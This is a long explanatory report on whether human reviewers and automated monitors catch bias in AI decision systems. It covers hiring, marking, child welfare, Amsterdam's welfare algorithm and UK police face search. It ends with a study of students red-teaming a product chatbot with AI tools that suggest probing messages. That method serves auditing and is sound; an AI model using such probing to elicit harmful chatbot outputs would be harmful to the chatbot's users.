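A sensible recruiter could approve each of these recommendations. Only the full list shows that the software rejected three women and passed three men with the same weak points. If Maria's application arrives on a Monday and David's arrives ten days later, with forty others in between, the recruiter is unlikely to connect them. Real applicants also differ in many more ways than these six do, so a difference between any two decisions nearly always has another possible explanation.

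Keeping count would not help one recruiter much either. Suppose ten recruiters each review 40 men and 40 women, and each approves interviews for 24 of the men and 18 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.75, but for a single recruiter z is about 1.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance. For all ten together, z is about 4.2. Somebody has to combine their decisions to find the gap, just as finding the gaps at pymetrics required collecting all the applications for one position.

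Some faults show up in a single case. For example, a recruiter who reads an applicant's résumé can see that the software overlooked a degree. Other faults don't show up this way, which helps explain why studies of human review have reached such different conclusions.

### Professionals in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on whether reviewers prevent discrimination, run by the European Commission's research centre. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did a task that stood in for a job, adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also did one that stood in for a loan, in which they received money that tripled in value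 and decided how much of it to pay back.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" AI graded applicants on age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used sex and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told the generic group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how many points each applicant had gained or lost for sex and nationality. These reviewers therefore had much more information about the bias than a recruiter normally would.

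The warning did not change how often people followed the AI. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The generic AI still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Even a weak influence can do this if it always favours the same group. If advice changes one decision in 20, always in a man's favour, 50 women lose their places in every 1,000 choices between a man and a woman.

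The fair AI had less effect on bias by nationality. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured Germans, although those in each country said they preferred applicants from their own. The fair AI did not reduce this bias, and people who used the generic AI discriminated against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one, so the fair AI did not stop people from acting on their preferences. The researchers had also been concerned that it would help people discriminate more precisely, but it did not.

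Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much discrimination the reviewers prevented. The reviewers probably prevented some, since they often ignored an AI that strongly favoured men. But they ignored the fair AI just as often, which reduced its benefits too.

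Following either AI would have earned most participants more money than their own choices did. For the generic AI, this means an employer or a reviewer can profit from discriminatory advice. In later interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

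### Following the AI up to 90% of the time

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found that people followed biased advice much more closely. Their 528 participants were American adults recruited online, most with little or no hiring experience. In each trial, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard trials where participants had not paid attention. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, indicated each candidate's race.

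Each participant did one trial without AI and one each with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI and based its moderate bias on how often three real language models had favoured White candidates. They also tested the reverse bias. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Half of the 16 occupations had high status, such as construction manager, and half had low status, such as housekeeper.

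Since participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, they always chose more from one group than from the other. The table shows how often White candidates were the larger group, based on 1,526 trials:

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
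|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The widely quoted figure of 90% applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs, where it held whichever group the AI favoured. The results for moderate bias may matter more to employers, because those bias rates came from real models and participants' choices matched them almost exactly. Participants had little chance of noticing a pattern, since each saw severe bias in only one trial.

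A low opinion of the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. When severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as favouring White men for high-status jobs, participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 percentage points. When the severe bias went against stereotypes, their choices moved by 49 points. They may have recognised only the more familiar kind of discrimination. Participants' experience of hiring, knowledge of AI in hiring and stated beliefs about race did not help to predict their decisions.

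Several differences between the two experiments could explain why one group followed the AI so much more closely. The Washington participants were mostly not professionals, had little time, and received no warning about the AI. They were also choosing between equally good candidates, so in each trial they could reasonably use the recommendation as a tiebreaker. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave participants other grounds for a decision. Real applicant pools contain both kinds of choice. Reviewers probably have the most trouble correcting bias among applicants close to the cutoff, where paired tests also find the clearest effects.

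### Teachers and harsh marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*, reports an experiment that tested whether people correct a mistake less readily when they think an AI made it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers marked one student's exercise out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were right. Half were told that a colleague had already given the exercise a 5, and half that an AI system had. The suggested mark was always wrong, either too harsh for work that deserved an 8 or too lenient for work that deserved a 2.

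The researchers measured a "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's final mark and the correct one. Despite its name, it does not compare groups of students, so the study contains no evidence about racial or gender gaps in marking.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks an average of 1.38 points from the correct one, compared with 1.58 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the colleague group's average error, which hurt students who deserved a better mark. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average errors were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

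Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems more competent, which makes teachers reluctant to overrule it. Their data support this only partly, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

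The result suggests that if a marking system were too harsh on students from one ethnic group, teachers would correct slightly less of the error than if a colleague had made it. In practice they might correct even less, because the experiment gave them a checklist that made the right mark easy to work out, and most essays don't come with a checklist.

### Child-welfare workers who overruled a tool

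The best evidence in favour of human review comes from American child protection. When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. In the highest-risk cases, workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

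After the tool's launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, mostly by small amounts. To find out whether workers had noticed, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed score with the correct score in 11,802 reports. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. These decisions appear to have been sound, because more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

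Workers were less consistent when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases the tool flagged as highest-risk and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. In the middle of the scale, they showed little sign of noticing inflated scores.

The workers had two sources of information that the faulty scores left out, the caller's account of what was happening to the child and the family's records. The fault had often made the tool count past events as zero, but the correct entries were still in the county's database, where workers could look them up. Many workers had learned to read these records before the tool existed, and newer staff may be less able to do so. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that workers were told little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. This may have made them more willing to overrule it.

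A person could see these faults, like the overlooked degree, in a single case. They did not involve treating one race differently from another, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

### Did the workers reduce racial disparities?

Researchers have also compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier study after the county gave them corrected data on 35,697 children. They left out reports where workers had no choice about whether to investigate.

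| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points. Part of the reduction came from investigating fewer children of both races than the tool alone would have selected, but the ratio between the two races' investigation rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16.

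The first row shows that the gap was almost the same before the county introduced the tool, so the workers may have protected Black families mainly by continuing to decide much as before. They prevented the tool from adding a new disparity but did little to reduce the old one. The figures also can't show which gap was right, because they don't include how many children in each group needed help. By the tool's own measure of accuracy, the tool was right for 48.4% of children and the workers for 50.4%. The earlier data had put the tool ahead, and the researchers now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate.

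Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random set of families, covering about half of the 4,681 children, the teams could also look at a risk score, which they were free to ignore.

Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this estimate was only marginally significant. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also improved. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not focus on those with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past, which left them more attention for what the caller had just reported. The agency had deliberately kept current allegations out of the tool, so workers always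 had information that was not reflected in the score.

In this trial, the tool also seems to have reduced a racial disparity in workers' decisions. Without scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. With scores, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. Low scores may have helped by giving workers the same reference point for Black children as for other children. Workers looking at one family would otherwise lack that reference point. The sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

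Grimon and Mills estimate that if the tool alone had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. Workers who used the tool had smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the tool alone would have had, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

A recruiter who reviews a résumé screener's recommendations usually has less independent information than these workers. The recruiter reads the same résumé that the software scored, often with no equivalent of the caller's account. Talking to the applicant could add information, but recruiters seldom talk to applicants the software rejects. The doctors in the health-care study could consult patients' records, yet they corrected little of the tool's bias.

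### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One common proposal, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make reviewers reach their own decision before they see the AI's. This should reduce the AI's influence on how they read a case, but recent evidence from medicine is discouraging.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. The study concerned errors, not bias. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

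Requiring some of the physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve their performance. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study was small, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems would fail so abruptly. But the participants saw a long series of cases and only had to notice that the AI was wrong more often. A bias against one group would be harder to notice, because the AI would still be right about most people.

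Cognitive forcing also failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial with medical students. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which cites the trial, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers make different mistakes. The same reasoning applies to bias. A recruiter who distrusts career gaps will reject Maria before seeing the software's recommendation, and a matching recommendation will then look like confirmation.

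Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's recommendation could still be useful to an auditor, because it records what they decided without the AI. Comparing those decisions with the final ones for each group would show whether the software had changed the outcomes. The auditor would do this afterwards across many cases, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing anything.

### Training

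Training has slightly more support. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in courses on unconscious bias. Participants who took it first made less stereotyped choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher.

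This result is fragile. Task order had a significant effect overall, but none of the specific comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded about stereotypes rather than from learning about their own. The reminder came just before the task, and nobody tested whether it would still work a month later. Such a reminder also would not help reviewers detect a bias that runs against their stereotypes or is unrelated to them.

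Another approach is to teach reviewers about the software's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. But the professionals in Italy and Germany followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even after a direct warning. A warning may not be enough without instructions on how to respond. A recruiter who knows that the software marks women down still doesn't know whether it was wrong about Maria, or how much to add to her score.

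### Showing reviewers the pattern

Group-level feedback addresses the problem more directly because it gives reviewers information that single cases lack. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The Commission's experiment did not test this recommendation, which is based on the Commission's interviews and on plausibility.

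For the office manager's job, such feedback might show that the software recommended 60% of men and 45% of women over six months, and that recruiters overturned 8% of its rejections of men but 3% of its rejections of women. The difference in recommendation rates would suggest possible bias in the software, and the difference in overturn rates would suggest possible bias among the recruiters. To produce this feedback, the employer would have to combine the whole team's results and know each applicant's gender.

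Even good feedback shows a reviewer that something has probably gone wrong without showing which applicants were affected. A recruiter might respond by approving more women at random, which could be unfair to other applicants and would leave the fault in the software. It would be safer to let recruiters pause the system and have somebody re-examine the rejected applications as a group.

An employer could also show reviewers comparable cases. When the software recommends rejecting Maria because of her two years out of work, the screen could show David and other earlier applicants with similar gaps, along with the recommendations they received. The recruiter could then see part of the pattern in a single case, as the workers in Allegheny County could see the missing records. This would depend on the software choosing fair comparisons, and none of these studies tested the approach.

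## Finding harm after a system goes live

A rejected applicant sees even less than the recruiter who approved the rejection. The applicant may not know that software was involved and can't see how it treated anyone else. Harm in a live system is therefore usually found when someone compares many cases, or when a single case is obviously wrong on its own.

### Complaints, courts and the press

People complain or appeal only when they know about a decision, think it was wrong and are able to challenge it. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he found out about a week later, after complaining, that facial recognition software had picked him out.

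*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that Thames Valley Police told the man his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the officer who replied to him saw no need to raise the case for "wider organisational learning", because a strategic review of the technology was already under way. Complaints can get one person a quick answer, but an organisation that handles each complaint separately won't see a pattern.

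Complaint counts can also be misleading about which group is harmed more. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 100 men and 200 women, and 10% of those men appeal but only 3% of the women do. The employer receives ten appeals from men and six from women, and may conclude that the software wrongly rejects more men.

A court case needs an identifiable victim, a lawyer and legal grounds, and can take years. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. The EU's AI Act may not make such cases much easier. Deman (2026) argues that the Act has a gap in its coverage of emergent bias, which arises once a system is in use, and that it leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to older laws.

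Journalists and campaign groups can compare many cases if they can get the records, but their investigations often come late. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The public learned of the algorithm behind the risk profiles only in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Obtaining code and data for other welfare systems took more than a year of argument, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

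A records request can also reveal bias in how people use a system. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained figures on the people whose faces South Wales Police officers chose to scan with a phone in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, says that 24% of those scanned were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. Members of minorities were about four times as likely as other people to be scanned, relative to population, and about 2.5 times as likely relative to arrests. This gap comes from the officers' choices, so no test of the matching software would find it. The figures came out in November 2026, more than ten months after the last scan. Freedom of information laws generally don't cover private employers, so this method seldom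 works for résumé screeners.

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the press, so they miss harms the press doesn't cover. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest in UK* (2026), which software generated from a news article, appeared seven weeks after Choudhury's arrest. The AI Incident Database's entry on the police algorithm includes the Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), published about 12 years after police began using face search. These databases help people find similar cases, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how common a harm is.

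### How automated monitors work

An automated monitor can flag possible harm before anyone complains. The simplest kind recalculates each group's selection rate every month and sends an alert if a gap appears between groups. This requires data on which group each applicant belongs to, and it detects gaps sooner when more people apply.

Suppose an update to a résumé screener cuts the share of women it passes from 50% to 45%, while the share for men stays at 50%. With 200 men and 200 women applying each month, the z-statistic for the difference in a single month would be about 1, which chance could easily produce. An employer would need nearly 1,600 applicants of each sex, or eight months of data, for an 80% chance of reaching the usual threshold of 1.96. For a group with ten applicants a month, it would take more than six years to have the same chance of detecting the same drop.

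Testing ten groups every month at the 5% level would also produce about six false alarms a year. A cumulative sum chart reduces this problem by adding up small gaps that persist:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k)

Here gₜ is this month's gap in percentage points, k is a gap small enough to ignore, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total S passes a set limit. If k is 2 and the limit is 12, a steady gap of five points triggers an alarm in the fifth month, while a single month with a gap of eight points does not. Somebody has to choose k and the limit. Lower values catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

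A drift monitor compares incoming cases or output scores with those from the system's training or testing. It can work within days because it doesn't require checking whether any decision was right. However, it detects change rather than unfairness, so it would not have been expected to flag the health-care tool's bias, which was there from the start.

Chatbots often do not make decisions that can be counted. Their operators can instead use a classifier or model judge to label logged conversations that may contain harm, group similar ones and pass examples to staff. But harmful conversations are rare, so most flags will be wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 demeans somebody, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

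Log analysis also misses harm that no single conversation reveals. If a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men, each answer may sound sensible on its own, and the log may not record the user's sex. People who stopped using the product after a bad answer leave few logs, and a judge that works poorly in Igbo will miss more of the harm to people who write in it. Companies publish little about how often these monitors miss bias in live use, so most of the public evidence on monitoring comes from government systems.

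In one encouraging case, Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, before the data protection regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). But summary figures can leave out important details. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts in a trial that scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That is about one error per 153,000 faces. If every arrest followed a correct alert and there were no other alerts, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7%. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the rate, and neither figure shows which groups the errors affected.

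### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested a system for bias before and after launch and kept unusually detailed records. In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the system, using records and test results the city had shared.

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

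The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. It gave each application a risk score and sent those scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

From autumn 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to drop some variables, including age, but its main objection was to the project itself. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and should stop. Henk Kroon, an advocate for welfare recipients, feared that errors would become harder to correct because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls".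 No bias test could have resolved these objections, since a system can have equal error rates for every group and still investigate too many people.

#### The tests and the correction

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

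The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. Their errors ran the other way, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports shows how much the verdict on the first model depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
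| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged (false alarm rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch nationals worse. The measures conflict because, according to the city's labels, about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the others warranted investigation. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps, so Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing one gap will always widen another is too strong. The labels may also be biased, since they came from human investigators.

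The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that every group would face needless investigations at the same rate. To do this, it reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and it did the reverse among those who had not. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a need for investigation.

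The gap by nationality nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

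#### What happened in live use

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

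There were probably too many flags because the 0.56 cutoff was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff could have fixed the excess. Nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would be 2.1. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the correction was unreliable than that the model had acquired a lasting bias against women.

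It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' check, while the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

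Amsterdam found the problem within months because it had the applicants' demographic details, checked whether flags were correct, and had decided beforehand to judge the pilot on bias. But its monitoring covered only the groups it had listed. Bias also remained in the process after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to caseworkers whose errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

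In 2025, *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, still stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That statement described the tests before launch, and the entry did not mention that the live results had been different.

### The British police's face search

British police took much longer to find bias in a system already in wide use. Since 2013 they have been able to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with photographs of people they have arrested. The Police National Database now holds about 19 million of these photographs. The software returns faces that score above a similarity threshold, and a trained operator and an investigator are supposed to check them.

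The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's own face wasn't in the database, so any match was false. The table shows how often such a search returned at least one match:

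| Group | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall rates of false matches were 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. The figure for White people appears to be based on false matches for a single volunteer, so the exact ratio between groups is very uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The laboratory used clear photographs, and blurred CCTV images could give different rates.

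A threshold of 0.9 removed the false matches, but it also made the software miss more correct ones. In other searches, for people who were in the database, the software found 99.0% of them at 0.8 and 91.9% at 0.9. At 0.9 it found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people.

A false match mainly threatens the person wrongly matched from the database, who is often from the same group as the suspect. The laboratory estimated that if suspects had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales, Black women would be about 1% of suspects but 9% of the people falsely returned as the best match at a threshold of 0.7.

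#### From launch to discovery

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Police gain face search in the national database |
| 2021 | The Home Office, the interior ministry, upgrades the algorithm |
| 2022 | Its tests find more false positives for women and differences between racial groups |
| March 2024 | It receives the laboratory's draft findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
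| October 2024 | Ministers learn of it |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the findings |

The public therefore learned of the bias 12 years after face search began and about four years after the upgrade. The Home Office had the draft for 21 months of that time, according to the dates in *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard about the bias only a week or so before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

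UK police chiefs raised the match threshold for facial recognition searches after learning that the system was biased, then reversed the change the following month, according to documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained of losing leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

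That fall doesn't show how many useful leads police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Either many of the lost leads were false, or real suspects' pictures score much lower than the volunteers' did. Police would have needed to record which matches proved correct to tell these explanations apart.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose the threshold the police use. However, *Summary* (2025), the Home Office's account of the test, reports a success rate above 99% at that threshold. In the laboratory's results, a success rate that high corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.8 or lower, where the gaps are large. The same document describes the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

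The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Upgrading the existing Cognitec software might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed a new independent body to monitor police use of such technology and enforce standards.

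### Tracing what happened to people

The laboratory's test measured false matches between photographs, so it can't show how many people police questioned or arrested because of those matches. In January 2026, an MP asked the government for an estimate of misidentifications. Jones, the minister, replied without giving one but said that the police inspectorate would look at whether the bias had affected anyone.

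According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the inspectors' November 2026 report, the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead. The inspectors also found that heavy reliance on matches had led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The post adds that police did not always log their use of the system, which means a false match could not always be traced to the person it affected.

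Choudhury's case shows some of the harm that the rates don't measure. Wilding and Booth report that police held him for nearly ten hours, that neighbours saw officers lead him away in handcuffs, and that he couldn't work the next day. His photograph was in the database only because he had been wrongfully arrested in 2021. The second arrest added another photograph, which he fears could lead to more false matches, and he has to explain his arrests when he applies for security clearance.

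It is harder to determine whether algorithmic bias caused his arrest. Bias is a plausible cause because, at a threshold of 0.8, nearly all false matches of Asian people would disappear if such matches were as rare as they are for White people. But the threshold used in his case is unknown, and the police say officers made their own visual comparison before arresting him. Up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. His case came to light because he complained and then spoke to journalists.

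Amsterdam's data have a similar limit. The city gave Lighthouse Reports counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group, which don't show how long wrongly flagged applicants waited for money or whether they fell into debt. To find out, an auditor could compare a random sample of them with a similar sample of applicants the system did not flag, checking payment records over the following months and interviewing some people from each sample. The operator has to keep the flags, the reviewers' decisions and applicants' contact details from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct them years later.

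## Dividing the work between people and AI as systems improve

An organisation that audits an AI system can give a task to people, give it to software, or have software make proposals and a person decide. The third option is popular because it seems to combine the software's speed with the person's judgement, but it works only if the person examines the proposals and sometimes rejects them.

### An audit of a shopping chatbot, with and without AI

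Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this arrangement on a chatbot that recommends products. They built a website where people could look for the chatbot's failures with the help of three AI tools. The first suggests messages to send, such as a question from somebody who can't afford their mother's medication and wants a supplement instead. The second reads the finished conversation and flags a possible failure, with a category and a severity. The third drafts a report. The person can change or ignore anything the tools produce, and makes the final decision on whether the chatbot failed.

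The 71 participants were students on one course at an American university, and most had never done any red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the tools and 12 minutes without them, and about half of them started with the tools. Bias was only one of eight kinds of failure, alongside others such as dangerous advice and invented facts, and these results cover all eight:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
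|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that students judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories covered per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Kinds of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

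The benefit was uneven. Thirty students had a higher success rate with AI, six had a lower one, and 35 found no failures with or without it.

Each student tried more strategies with AI, and the median number of students who tried each strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. But the group as a whole used every strategy and covered every kind of failure with or without AI. Such tools might therefore add little coverage for a company with 71 auditors but a lot for a company with three.

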